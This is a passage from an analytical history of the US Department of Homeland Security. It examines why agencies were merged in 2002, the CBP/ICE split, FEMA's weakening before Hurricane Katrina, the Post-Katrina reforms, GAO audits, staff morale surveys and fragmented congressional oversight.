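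There was a sensible case for leaving these agencies out. The CIA worked abroad, most FBI cases had nothing to do with terrorism, and public health agencies dealt mainly with ordinary disease. But if having many other duties was a reason to exclude an agency, the White House did not apply it consistently, because the Coast Guard and FEMA, which it included, also spent most of their time on other work.

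### Warnings before the department opened

Four days after Bush announced the proposal, the journalist Anne Laurent wrote that it was "almost certainly doomed to fail", but that Congress was close to certain to pass it. Government Executive's *Failure Foretold* (2005) reprinted her words.

Daalder and Destler reported that the agencies in Ridge's border plan feared their other duties would suffer if they joined a body whose main task was stopping terrorists. Another critic, Dave McIntyre of the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, a Virginia think tank, pointed to how slowly the armed forces had unified. Congress established the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1947, he said, but the services lacked fully clear lines of communication until a second law in 1986. In December 2002 GAO cautioned that the merger would need substantial budget increases to have a chance of success.

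In August 2002, a group of scholars who disagreed with the White House about the new department's design proposed an alternative that would also have combined the border agencies, according to Government Executive's *Border agencies should be merged in new security department, say scholars* (2002). They agreed with the White House that the border needed a single manager.

### Better coordination as an explanation

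The official reason for the merger was better coordination, which is a convincing reason for merging the border agencies. According to Elaine Kamarck, who had run the Clinton administration's program to reform government, an INS agent who found something suspicious had to go up the chain of command before telling Customs. A shared superior could shorten that route and make two agencies at the same crossing use the same rules and equipment.

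Daalder and Destler also argued that the border agencies got too little attention because none of them did work central to its department. Customs had been part of the Treasury since 1789, but Treasury secretaries cared mostly about other things. In a department devoted to security, the secretary would care about the same inspectors' work, and Congress would ask about it.

Coordination explains the rest of the department less well. It took on flood insurance, rescuing boaters and enforcing fishing rules because the agencies that did this work moved into it. The White House moved the whole Coast Guard, but it could have left some of these functions behind. Much of the authority over customs revenue stayed at the Treasury, and much of the agricultural inspection service stayed at the Department of Agriculture.

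### The argument of "Crisis Bureaucracy"

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) offers a political explanation for why Bush first opposed a department and then proposed one far larger than any rival plan. It argues that he changed his position partly to avoid losing a major legislative battle, and that he proposed such a large merger because it served domestic goals unrelated to security.

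They reasoned that a president who wants less regulation of, say, pollution at sea can try to repeal the rules or cut the regulator's budget, but both are visible and likely to provoke opposition. In a crisis, the president can instead move the regulator into a security department and give it new security duties with little or no new money. The agency then has to take staff and equipment from its older work. This attracts less attention because nobody has voted to weaken that work and voters are watching the new threat.

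*Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) describes an earlier example of the same problem that did not involve a merger. From the 1970s to the 1990s, legislators hostile to gun regulation pressed the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to help with more criminal cases, without giving it matching resources. The number of licensed gun dealers rose by nearly two thirds between 1973 and 1994, while the number of inspectors fell slightly. The bureau inspected 54.7 percent of dealers in 1969 but only 4.8 percent in 1998. Enforcement can therefore collapse without any change in an agency's legal duties.

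Cohen and colleagues relied on three main pieces of evidence about the motives behind DHS. First, the White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its aides had identified security risks in the merger. Second, legislators and agency staff understood at the time that the agencies' older duties were at risk. Third, the president promised that the merger would cost nothing extra, while his aides considered adding bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA. The scholars thought this promise and the possible additions made little sense unless the White House wanted to affect the agencies' older work. They left open how far the president and his advisers had consciously planned that effect.

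### Testing the motive

Each piece of evidence has a simpler explanation. The electoral rivalry Light describes can explain the department's size, since a White House that wanted to take the issue back from Senate Democrats had to offer something bigger than their bill. The promise of no extra cost suited an administration that had just called the idea big government, and Light reports that Congress also wanted no budget increase. Savings from removing duplication were supposed to pay for the new work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA had obvious security duties, at reactors and in aviation, and the G-5 had instructions to consider everything.

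The Coast Guard is also an awkward main example. Cuéllar notes that Ridge at first advised against including it, but Ridge's border plan of December 2001 had included it. So had the Hart-Rudman Commission, months before the attacks, and Lieberman's bill. People with no apparent wish to weaken environmental rules reached the same conclusion on security grounds. It is less clear why the White House moved the Coast Guard's environmental work along with its patrol boats and created no office in the department to protect that work, though haste could explain this equally well as intent.

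The dispute over staff rights is stronger evidence that the White House used the merger for domestic ends. Lawlor told Brook and colleagues that the merger was "an opportunity to change the way federal civil service is wrought", and Daniels had asked the G-5 to include ideas from the president's existing management program. Lawlor denied any partisan motive, but the drafters openly pursued a goal that predated the attacks and went well beyond terrorism. This makes the general claim of *Crisis Bureaucracy* more believable, though changing staff rules is a different goal from weakening regulation.

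### Testing the squeeze on older duties

Older duties could have suffered whether or not anyone intended it. Cuéllar reported that Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life, 43 percent fewer on marine safety, and 64 percent fewer on environmental protection. Annual spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

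The timing weakens any claim that the merger caused the drop in hours. The drop was measured by comparing April 2002 to March 2003 with the period before, and the Coast Guard joined DHS only in March 2003. The shift had begun almost immediately after the attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard for Success* reported that port security rose from less than 2 percent of the service's activity to 56 percent by the first week of October 2001. To make room, the Coast Guard, then still in the Transportation Department, cut back on fisheries enforcement, drug interdiction and boating safety, but not on search and rescue.

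Cuéllar acknowledged that the cuts began before the merger, but argued that the merger made them permanent. His count of new regulations gives this some support. The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six Clinton years, 2.6 in the first two Bush years and about two after it joined DHS. It issued about one rule with large economic effects a year before the transfer, and none in its first four years in the department. It blamed its counterterrorism workload for delaying one major rule on oil spills. These numbers are small, and a Republican administration might have issued fewer rules anyway.

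Cuéllar also used the department's figures to show that the share of its resources going to non-security work fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. But Light, writing in 2007, put the share of the budget outside homeland security at 35 percent. Such a large gap suggests the two were counting different things, and part of the apparent fall may come from changes in what the department called homeland security.

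Congress had foreseen the risk, so the act barred the department from diminishing or neglecting functions unrelated to security unless Congress explicitly agreed. Dietrich (2015), in *Protecting DHS Component Pre-9/11 Functions*, used budgets from 2004 onward to check whether the rule had worked, and found mixed results. FEMA's program of emergency food and shelter for poor people received $152 million in 2004 and $120 million in 2015, although FEMA's total budget had grown. At the Coast Guard, money for buoys and other navigation aids rose by about two thirds between 2004 and 2012, faster than the service's total budget. Money for protecting marine life rose by only about 15 percent, less than inflation.

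The Coast Guard's budget grew by more than half over those eight years, so the prediction of new duties without new money was only partly right. Dietrich could not trace many other functions because the department kept merging its budget categories. The training center for federal police, for example, went from ten categories to two. From 2013, the Coast Guard's budget no longer listed navigation aids or marine life separately, which made it harder for Congress to tell whether the department was complying with the act.

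## 2003 to 2006: the merger and Hurricane Katrina

By the time DHS opened in March 2003, the White House had changed the arrangement of border agencies that Congress had planned. The Homeland Security Act had kept the Customs Service whole and put the INS's enforcement work in a new Bureau of Border Security. On January 30, 2003, the White House announced that it would break up both agencies and recombine their parts into two new ones. The citizenship and immigration services, which the act had already separated from the INS, became a third component.

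| New component | Main tasks | Staff came from |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Inspecting people and goods at ports of entry, patrolling the border between them | Customs, INS and agricultural inspectors, Border Patrol |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Investigating smuggling and immigration crimes, detaining and deporting people | Customs and INS investigators, INS detention officers |
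| Citizenship and Immigration Services | Deciding applications for immigration benefits | INS services staff |

The department's inspector general, Richard Skinner, later tried to find out why. His office's *An Assessment of the Proposal to Merge CBP and ICE* (2005) reports that almost nobody had objected to combining the inspectors. GAO had recommended a single management for border inspections in 1993, and with the change travelers would meet one agency at the border instead of two or three.

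Separating the inspectors from the investigators was much harder to explain. Every member of the planning teams who worked on border security had advised against it, because investigators depended on what inspectors found. Skinner's staff could not find any document that gave the reasons. According to one senior official, the planners first considered a small agency for immigration enforcement away from the border. They thought it would be too small to justify its own support staff, so they added detention officers, then immigration investigators, then customs investigators, until it was large enough. Other planners had worried that a single border agency of nearly 47,000 people would be unmanageable.

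The new reporting lines made disputes harder to settle. In the INS, a district director had authority over both the inspectors at an airport and the officers who ran the detention cells. After the split, the lowest official with authority over both was Asa Hutchinson, the under secretary for border and transportation security in Washington. His office had too few staff to monitor the two components and no clear control of their budgets. Unlike Tom Ridge when he was a White House coordinator, Hutchinson was formally in command, but he faced similar limits.

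The computer systems made the merger harder. DHS had inherited separate payroll systems, and CBP and ICE shared intelligence mainly through an old Treasury database not designed for the purpose. Most CBP staff lacked access to important information that ICE entered. ICE changed its case-tracking system, which left its immigration records incomplete for several quarters. Accounting problems and budget shortfalls led to a hiring freeze.

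### More arrests, fewer detention beds

Detention shows how the split worked in practice. The Border Patrol, now in CBP, arrested people who crossed the border illegally. ICE had to hold and deport those who could not be sent straight back. The two components prepared their budgets separately, and neither knew what the other was planning.

Border Patrol arrests rose by 25 percent between the 2003 and 2004 fiscal years, to 1.16 million. Arrests of people from countries other than Mexico, who usually could not return at once, rose by 52 percent to 75,389. ICE's detention capacity then shrank. The agency held an average of 21,898 people a day in 2004 and 19,644 in March 2005. This made the Border Patrol's work less effective, because ICE deported 97 percent of people who were in detention when they received a removal order but only about 18 percent of those who were free.

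In August 2004, DHS authorized the Border Patrol to order some removals without a hearing before an immigration judge. The law required detention for most people in this process, so the Border Patrol agreed to send ICE no more than 30 cases a day. It regularly exceeded this limit, and no official close to the work could enforce it. Skinner's staff estimated that the excess came to more than 1,800 cases a year and would cost ICE about $9 million. Meanwhile, ICE was reserving 250 beds in Otay Mesa, California, for a border operation in Arizona. The operation had never used more than 150 of them in four months, but the local ICE director had instructions to keep the rest free.

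Skinner relied largely on interviews with more than 600 people, many of whom disliked the new structure. Lack of money also explains part of the problem, since a single agency with too few beds would also have had to release people. Former INS managers admitted that the INS had sometimes increased arrests without planning for detention. The broken agreement is better evidence against the split, because at the INS a regional director could have settled the matter. Skinner thought it was too early to say whether the structure alone had made border security worse.

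### Chertoff's reorganization

Michael Chertoff, a former federal judge, replaced Ridge as secretary in February 2005 and ordered a review of the whole department. Skinner recommended merging CBP and ICE, and warned Chertoff that keeping them apart was "likely to aggravate, rather than remedy, the difficulties", according to Government Executive's *Chertoff warned of problems with separate border security agencies* (2005). On July 13, Chertoff announced that he would keep the two agencies separate, abolish the directorate above them, and have both report to the deputy secretary.

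Nextgov's *ICE and CBP merger talk gets contentious* (2005) reported that Stewart Baker, the department's head of policy, told a House subcommittee in November that a merger would disrupt both components and set DHS back a year. Skinner also expected some loss of productivity, but argued that undoing the split would cost less than it seemed because much of the physical move had never happened. Both were probably right that waiting had drawbacks, because CBP was already building up its own investigators to replace those it had lost to ICE, and each new post would make a later merger more difficult.

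In the same announcement, Chertoff said he planned to move FEMA's remaining work on preparing for disasters to a new directorate, leaving FEMA with response and recovery. The change was due to take effect on October 1, but Katrina struck on August 29.

### FEMA as an independent agency

President Carter created FEMA in 1979, partly to bring disaster preparation and response into one organization. It reported to the president, but its early record was poor. Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992 and caused $43.7 billion in damage, in 2005 prices. Officials at first assumed that the storm had missed the most heavily populated areas, which delayed help. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had chartered to advise on government, called FEMA "a patient in triage" and suggested abolishing it if it could not be reformed. The academy blamed neglect by Congress and the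 White House, irregular funding and political appointees of uneven quality.

President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, to lead FEMA. A year later the academy described Witt's appointment as the best thing that had happened to the agency. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs collected these assessments in *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of its 2006 report on Katrina. The chapter also cites studies from 2000 that used FEMA as a model for turning around a failing agency.

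President Bush's first FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, took office in 2001. He wanted states to handle more disasters themselves and told Congress that federal disaster aid might have become "an oversized entitlement program". He also hired Michael Brown, a lawyer who had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association, and soon made him acting deputy director. FEMA was still independent at the time.

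### What FEMA lost after 2003

Brown led FEMA into the new department. Bush had proposed putting all preparation for terrorism under FEMA, but Congress gave part of it to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. In September 2003, Ridge proposed moving most of FEMA's grants for state and local preparedness to that office. Brown warned that this would damage morale and disconnect FEMA from the people it was supposed to support, but Ridge went ahead with the move in January 2004.

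The grants had given FEMA a reason to work with states between disasters. Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, told senators that states now saw FEMA's staff only when a disaster happened. The grants also had a new emphasis on terrorism. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House select committee's report, describes how Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, asked for money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. Federal officials refused because the grants were for preparing for terrorism. Program officials replied that cities could buy equipment that was useful for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters, and GAO found that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted emergency crews to have applied to both.

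FEMA also lost control of the national plan for disasters. The Homeland Security Act had assigned FEMA the job of combining the government's existing plans into one. DHS instead gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, which hired a contractor. After emergency crews criticized the contractor's draft, staff in the secretary's office took over. The resulting National Response Plan created several new posts and committees above FEMA, including a "principal federal official" to coordinate the response at the scene.

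Officials gave different figures for how much money FEMA lost. Brown testified that DHS had taken $77.9 million over three years, or 14.8 percent of FEMA's discretionary spending account. In an earlier memo to Chertoff, he listed a permanent cut of 14.8 percent and further losses of $80 million and $90 million in the first two years. The department's finance chief admitted that it had taken $25 million. The deputy secretary said the money paid for shared services, such as copier maintenance, that were cheaper to buy together. DHS also turned down FEMA's 2004 request for $100 million to plan for catastrophes.

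The effects on staff are clearer. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent employees and left 15 to 20 percent of its posts empty, many for lack of money. Its national response teams had 125 to 175 members each after September 11, but only about 25 by 2005. In June 2004, the officers who led FEMA's work at disaster sites wrote to Brown that the teams were unprepared and had no money for training, exercises or equipment. Brown did not reply and later said he could not get the funds.

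### The days around landfall

Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, declared a state of emergency on Friday, August 26, 2005. On Saturday President Bush declared a federal emergency in the state, which allowed FEMA to send help before the storm. That day Mayor Ray Nagin of New Orleans asked residents to leave, but he did not order an evacuation until Sunday morning, less than 24 hours before landfall. Brown later said he knew that weekend that neither the city nor the federal government was ready. When he left for the Gulf Coast, his deputy, Patrick Rhode, took charge at headquarters. Rhode had organized events for Bush's 2000 campaign and had no emergency management experience before joining FEMA.

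Katrina reached southeastern Louisiana soon after six on Monday morning. Levees and flood walls failed, and New Orleans began to flood. As with Hurricane Andrew, many officials believed at first that the worst of the storm had missed populated areas. Brown asked Chertoff that day for 1,000 DHS employees and gave them two days to arrive. That evening Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer who had flown over the city in a Coast Guard helicopter, told Brown how bad the flooding was.

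On Tuesday Chertoff flew to Atlanta for a meeting about bird flu. That evening he declared Katrina an "incident of national significance" and named Brown the principal federal official. Both terms came from the National Response Plan, which had taken effect only that year. House investigators later concluded that Chertoff should have made the declaration by the previous Saturday. FEMA did not ask the Transportation Department for buses to evacuate people from the Superdome stadium until early Wednesday. The national response team FEMA sent to New Orleans was newly formed and had never trained together.

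Tens of thousands of people waited for days without enough food, water or medical care. On September 9, Chertoff put Thad Allen, a Coast Guard vice admiral, in charge of the response on the Gulf Coast. Brown resigned three days later. *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that more than 1,500 people died.

### Three inquiries

The House committee published its findings first, on February 15, 2006. The 520-page report listed hundreds of mistakes and misjudgments, according to a public radio summary, WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). But the committee also found that in some respects FEMA had done more than ever before, and that its efforts might have been enough in a smaller disaster.

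Eight days later, the White House published its own 228-page report, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*. It criticized inexperienced managers and poor planning but did not assign blame, and it devoted 20 pages to what had gone right. The White House (2006) listed 17 lessons and 125 recommendations, and set 11 urgent tasks to complete before the next hurricane season began on June 1.

The Senate committee took longer, holding 22 hearings, interviewing more than 325 witnesses and making 88 recommendations. American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported that the committee's explanation began with the failure of federal, state and local officials to prepare for a disaster they had been warned about. The committee was less sure about the president's role. Brown testified that he had repeatedly told senior White House staff that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe,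 but the White House did not give the senators the information they needed to check this.

### Did the merger cause the failure?

In April 2005, Dave Liebersbach, the president of the emergency managers' national association, told a House subcommittee that FEMA was relying on programs built up in earlier years. He said it had coped with the hurricanes of 2004 but would fail in a similar season five years later if the neglect of natural disasters continued. His testimony is good evidence that FEMA was getting weaker, although it also implies that joining DHS had not crippled it immediately.

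Brown's objections to Ridge's changes also came well before the storm, so he did not invent them to save his reputation. FEMA lost the grants in 2004, 20 months before Katrina, so that loss could have affected its work with the states. Losing its remaining preparedness work cannot have contributed in the same way, because Chertoff's plan had not taken effect when Katrina struck.

The extra layers of command are harder to assess. A FEMA director who reported to the president would not have needed the secretary to name a principal federal official. In *Additional Views*, a dissent from part of the Senate report, Senators Daniel Akaka, Frank Lautenberg and Mark Pryor argued that Katrina had exposed problems in both the chain of command and the budget, and that FEMA had worked better on its own. But the chain of command can explain only part of the delay, since the Senate committee found that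 Brown had refused to work within it. Brown also failed to cooperate with state officials in Louisiana, and that failure had little to do with FEMA's place in the government.

Several of FEMA's weaknesses predated DHS. Between 1992 and 2005, twelve studies found problems with the reservists who made up most of its disaster workforce. Scott Wells, one of its senior officers in Louisiana, told investigators that FEMA had never had the investment it needed for a very large response. Complaints about money and political appointees were much the same in 1992, when FEMA was independent, as in 2005, when it was part of DHS. Witt's success shows that an independent FEMA could improve under a good director, but his agency never had to rescue the population of a flooded city.

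The Coast Guard had also joined DHS in 2003, and it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina. David Walker, the head of GAO, used the Coast Guard as an example when he told senators that leadership and resources probably mattered more than whether an agency was in the department. The comparison is useful, but it is imperfect because the Coast Guard had kept its own command and its experienced officers, and its budget was growing.

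State and local decisions also mattered. An independent FEMA could not have ordered New Orleans to evacuate earlier, and it would still have depended on the city and state for much of the first response.

The merger made it easier to weaken FEMA and to put an inexperienced person in charge of it, although the Senate committee found "no evidence that the merger itself was indeed the problem" and blamed the decisions that DHS leaders made afterward. The Homeland Security Act let the secretary move functions between offices after giving Congress 60 days' notice, so Ridge and Chertoff could take work from FEMA without a new law. The White House also cited the act when it promoted Brown to under secretary without a new Senate confirmation, a reading that the committee disputed.

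The senators also had some reason to defend DHS, which their committee oversaw. Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, had sponsored one of the bills that led to the department's creation. Even so, the merger was probably not the main cause of the poor response to Katrina. An independent FEMA in 2005 would have had the same president, the same White House budget office, and quite possibly the same director. It might have kept its grants and its closer ties to the states, but those would not have given it the staff or equipment for a disaster on this scale.

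### The Post-Katrina Act

By the end of May 2006, members of Congress had introduced 11 bills to reorganize emergency management, eight of which would have made FEMA independent again (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, called FEMA "in shambles and beyond repair", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*. She and Lieberman wanted to replace it with a stronger agency, but keep the new agency inside DHS. It would prepare for disasters as well as respond to them, and its head could speak directly to the president.

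The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Reorganization Legislation in the 109th Congress* (2006) recorded that the Senate did not approve amendments to make FEMA independent. Collins and Lieberman's committee argued that DHS could reinforce FEMA with its own staff, ships and communications. Before 2005, the federal disaster plan had 12 emergency functions, such as providing shelter or medical care, and FEMA led only two of them. Under the new plan, DHS led or coordinated nine of 15. The committee's argument was not a strong reason for keeping FEMA in DHS, because a president can order separate departments to help one another.

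The committee's better argument was that much of the preparation for a hurricane is the same as for a terrorist attack. Two federal systems would have duplicated that work and confused the local officials who had to use both. DHS had created a version of this problem by separating FEMA from the preparedness grants, but Congress could correct that without removing FEMA from the department. Skinner added that moving FEMA out would only transfer its problems. He still held this view in 2009, when he warned that removal would cause "considerable upheaval" (Government Executive, *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks*, 2009). But bills to separate FEMA continued to appear, including one in 2025.

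Congress kept FEMA's name and passed most of the committee's other ideas as the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed in October 2006. The law returned preparedness grants and training programs to FEMA, but infrastructure protection stayed elsewhere in DHS. According to GAO, the law also created a center in FEMA to maintain the national response plan and called for a workforce strategy, recruitment bonuses and a reserve force for large disasters.

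Congress also responded to Brown's appointment by requiring FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management and at least five years as an executive. The head could now advise the president directly. In response to Ridge's transfers, Congress made FEMA a distinct entity within DHS and exempted it from the secretary's power to move functions between offices.

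## 2007 to 2026: audits, staff surveys and congressional oversight

Most of the agencies that merged to form DHS in 2003 are still part of it two decades later. Evidence on how the merger has worked comes mainly from GAO audits, surveys of federal employees, and counts of the congressional committees that oversee the department. These measure management, morale and the burden of oversight, but not how safe the country is.

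A poor score might reflect the merger or a problem the agencies would have had anyway, because nobody could observe the same agencies over the same years without a merger. The record on terrorism doesn't settle whether the merger helped, either. No foreign group has repeated an attack on the scale of September 11 in the United States, but the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department, none of which joined DHS, also changed how they worked after 2001.

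### GAO's High-Risk List

Every two years GAO publishes a High-Risk List of federal operations that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste and mismanagement, or that need major change. GAO added DHS in January 2003, before the department opened, because merging 22 agencies was risky and several of them already had serious management problems. It thought such a merger could take five to seven years.

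GAO rates most areas on five criteria: whether the agency has committed leaders, enough staff and money (capacity), a plan that deals with the causes of the problem, a way to monitor the plan, and evidence that the changes are working. The latest ratings, in GAO's *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025), were the same as in 2023.

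| Criterion | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Met | The secretary kept IT and finance among the department's priorities in 2024 |
| Capacity | Partially met | The Coast Guard and FEMA needed more resources to replace their financial systems |
| Action plan | Met | DHS updated its plan every six months |
| Monitoring | Met | DHS tracked each planned action and reported delays |
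| Demonstrated progress | Partially met | DHS had achieved seven of 14 outcomes |

An agency can meet three of these criteria by taking a problem seriously, writing a good plan and reporting on it. DHS has done that, but it still falls short on resources and results.

GAO has also narrowed what it rates. In 2010 it identified the management outcomes that DHS needed to achieve (30, according to DHS's *GAO High-Risk Management*). The next year it told the department to concentrate on staffing, purchasing, IT, finance and general management. In 2023, GAO narrowed the entry to IT and finance. By September 2024, DHS had achieved five of the six IT outcomes but only two of the eight in finance. The department has therefore made more progress than its 22 years on the list would suggest, though that progress took much longer than GAO expected.

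DHS's financial record is mixed. Auditors gave it a clean opinion on its financial statements for every fiscal year from 2013 to 2024, meaning they considered the figures reliable. They never gave it a clean opinion on its internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors, and DHS does not expect one before 2028. FEMA alone used six separate systems for finance and purchasing. But the Defense Department, formed by a merger in the 1940s, has never received a clean opinion even on its financial statements.

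GAO credits work on the DHS entry with more than $2.4 billion in financial benefits since 2003. These include fewer overpayments in flood insurance and security grants, and higher fees from airlines to pay for aviation security. GAO could have recommended most of these changes even if the agencies had stayed separate.

In February 2025, GAO added federal disaster assistance to the list. More than 30 federal entities have a role in disaster recovery, and they follow different rules and timetables and share little data. FEMA also fell short of its staffing targets between 2019 and 2022. Disaster aid is still fragmented two decades after FEMA joined DHS, which was created partly to reduce fragmentation. Most of the other entities were never in DHS, so this mainly reflects the merger's limited scope.

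The 2025 ratings cover events only up to the start of January that year, so they describe DHS at the end of the Biden administration and not the changes that followed.

### What employees reported

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, used an annual government survey to score each agency out of 100 on how engaged and satisfied its employees were. Its president, Max Stier, wrote in a *Statement for the record* (2021) for a House committee that DHS had ranked last among large agencies since 2012. The figures below come from that statement and two editions of the Partnership's rankings, *Best Places to Work Agency Rankings* and *2024 Best Places to Work in the Federal Government Rankings* (2025).

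| Year | DHS rank among large agencies | DHS score | Government-wide score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17th of 17 | 52.3 | 61.7 | 9.4 |
| 2020 | 17th of 17 | 61.1 | 69.0 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 14th of 18 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 2.6 |

The difference between DHS's score and the government-wide score is more useful than DHS's score alone. DHS gained almost nine points in 2020, but the whole government gained more than seven, so most of that increase was not specific to DHS. The later improvement was specific to DHS. FEDagent's *How Federal Law Enforcement Agencies Ranked in the Best Places to Work* reported that in 2023 the department rose about six points, moved up to 14th place and was the most improved large agency.

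Morale scores varied widely among DHS components in 2024, which suggests that belonging to the department was not the main cause of low morale. Citizenship and Immigration Services scored 77.8, the Coast Guard 75.9 and FEMA 74.7, all well above the government-wide figure. ICE scored 62.7, the Transportation Security Administration 60.7 and CBP 60.3. The FBI, which stayed out of the merger, scored 63.8, and the Justice Department as a whole scored 61.3. These similar scores suggest that enforcement work explains a good part of DHS's low average, although Justice might have had other problems.

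The merger also can't explain how fast scores changed. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which was in DHS throughout, ranked 90th of 420 agency subdivisions in 2019, 339th of 411 in 2020 and, by 2024, third among the 30 largest. Stier suggested possible reasons for the department's low morale, including its size, its very different components, stressful work and vacancies in senior posts. He called leadership the most important influence on engagement across the government.

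There is better evidence against a smaller merger inside DHS. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which DHS formed from older offices, ranked last of more than 400 subdivisions in 2019. According to FEDweek, GAO told a Senate committee that the office had asked its staff about the ranking and found that one cause was the merged offices' different cultures. Staff also complained about leadership and communication, so the merger only partly explains the ranking.

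Low morale matters if it makes agencies work worse. The Partnership found that among nearly 150 veterans' hospitals, those with more satisfied and committed staff had happier patients and lost fewer nurses. But good management may produce both contented staff and good care, so the finding does not show that raising morale would make the border more secure.

The survey series ended when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, canceled the 2025 survey. The Partnership for Public Service ran its own survey in November and December, and DHS scored 26.1 against 32 for the government as a whole, according to the Partnership's *Survey finds Trump administration failing to effectively manage government*. This score should not be compared with the 2024 score, which was 39 points higher. The new survey had about 11,000 respondents instead of more than a million,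 and the Partnership's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology* warns against comparing it with earlier years. Of the 1,100 or so respondents from DHS, only 56 worked at ICE, according to the Partnership's *Survey data points to profound loss of confidence*.

In July 2026, OPM told agencies to run their own surveys. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) asked them to include ten common questions and submit the results within 90 days. *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (Wagner, 2026) reported warnings from employees and good-government groups that shorter surveys would miss important information about how agencies were doing. The ten questions may allow some comparison between agencies, but nobody will be able to extend the old series into the years when DHS changed most.

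### More than 90 committees

Congress merged the agencies into one department but did not consolidate its own committees' oversight of them. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with authority over some part of DHS. It recommended that each chamber have one main committee for the department, but later counts were no lower.

| Period | Committees and subcommittees | Source of the count |
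|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 88 | 9/11 Commission |
| About 2010 | 108 | Heritage Foundation |
| 2011 to 2012 | 92 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 2021 | More than 90 | Good Authority |

The counts of congressional oversight bodies come from groups that wanted Congress to simplify its oversight, and their methods seem to differ. The Heritage Foundation's *Stopping the Chaos* described growth from 86 to 108 in the department's first seven years. The National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012) also listed 108. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), in a newspaper advertisement, gave 92 for roughly the same period and counted 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups separately. The evidence that the number has stayed around 90 or higher is stronger than the evidence that it has grown quickly.

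Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021) reports that seven full committees in the House alone had authority over some aspect of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a single component of the department. They included Agriculture, Judiciary, and Ways and Means, because CBP's predecessors had come from the departments those committees oversaw. The Defense Department is much larger, but it answers mainly to one armed services committee in each chamber.

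The most common complaint is that officials spend too much time preparing testimony and answering letters. Pam Turner, who had handled relations with Congress for DHS, called the situation a "tipping point" in Federal News Network's *With 108 Congressional bosses, DHS at oversight 'tipping point'*. The Daily Signal's *Excessive Oversight Harms U.S. Homeland Security* (2014) reported a different objection from former members of the 9/11 Commission, who argued that a committee that sees only a few components cannot judge which of the department's tasks should come first.

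When many committees oversee a department, some matters can also go unexamined. In 2020 the department's intelligence office sent reports about journalists to police in Portland, Oregon, and Congress did little about it. Good Authority cited this as a case where no committee was sure it was responsible. It also cited research finding that an agency overseen by more committees tends to be influenced less by Congress and more by the White House. An agency that gets conflicting instructions from Congress can choose which to follow, or wait for the president to decide.

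In September 2004 a temporary House committee recommended a permanent Committee on Homeland Security, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the House created one in January 2005. The Senate gave responsibility for homeland security to its existing Governmental Affairs Committee. But other committees in both chambers kept much of their authority. For example, the House Transportation Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee still oversaw the Coast Guard.

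Members of Congress had good reasons to resist going further. A seat on a committee with authority over the border or disaster aid lets a member influence spending, question officials on television and take part in debates that voters care about. A single homeland security committee would have taken these opportunities from hundreds of members and given them to a few dozen. In 2002 the president could overrule cabinet secretaries who wanted to keep their agencies, but nobody could overrule the committee chairs in the same way.

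Changing the written rules might not have been enough either. When it is unclear which committee should handle a bill, the chamber's parliamentarian decides, and each decision becomes a precedent for similar bills. Formal rule changes have usually followed what committees were already doing. In 2017 and 2021, House committees signed agreements to coordinate their work on DHS, but they kept their separate powers.

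### Unity of Effort

The department's leaders coordinated agencies more successfully when they did not try to move them. Jeh Johnson, who became secretary in December 2013, started a program called Unity of Effort in April 2014. Component heads met regularly to discuss priorities, and the department reviewed their budget requests together. A revived Joint Requirements Council compared the equipment that components wanted to buy, to keep them from developing separate versions of the same thing. DHS also set up three joint task forces for the southern border and its approaches, under the Coast Guard, CBP and ICE.

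The program was a sensible response to failures like the one over detention beds in 2005, but its measured results are modest. GAO judged in 2016 that the council's approach was generally sound, but the council was still working out how to influence spending. In 2020 the DHS inspector general found that the department could not determine what the task forces cost or whether they were effective.

Morale improved at about the same time. GAO's *DHS Management* reported that employee engagement rose in 2016 and 2017 after five years of decline. Unity of Effort may have helped, but DHS was also carrying out separate plans to improve morale, and the scores do not show how much either contributed.

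### A separate agency for cybersecurity

In November 2018, Congress turned the National Protection and Programs Directorate, part of the department's headquarters, into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The directorate had a vague name and an odd mix of duties, including guarding federal buildings and managing fingerprint records. Those two jobs moved elsewhere in DHS. CISA continued to help federal agencies, states and companies protect computer networks and critical infrastructure such as power plants. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws, but it mostly advises private companies.

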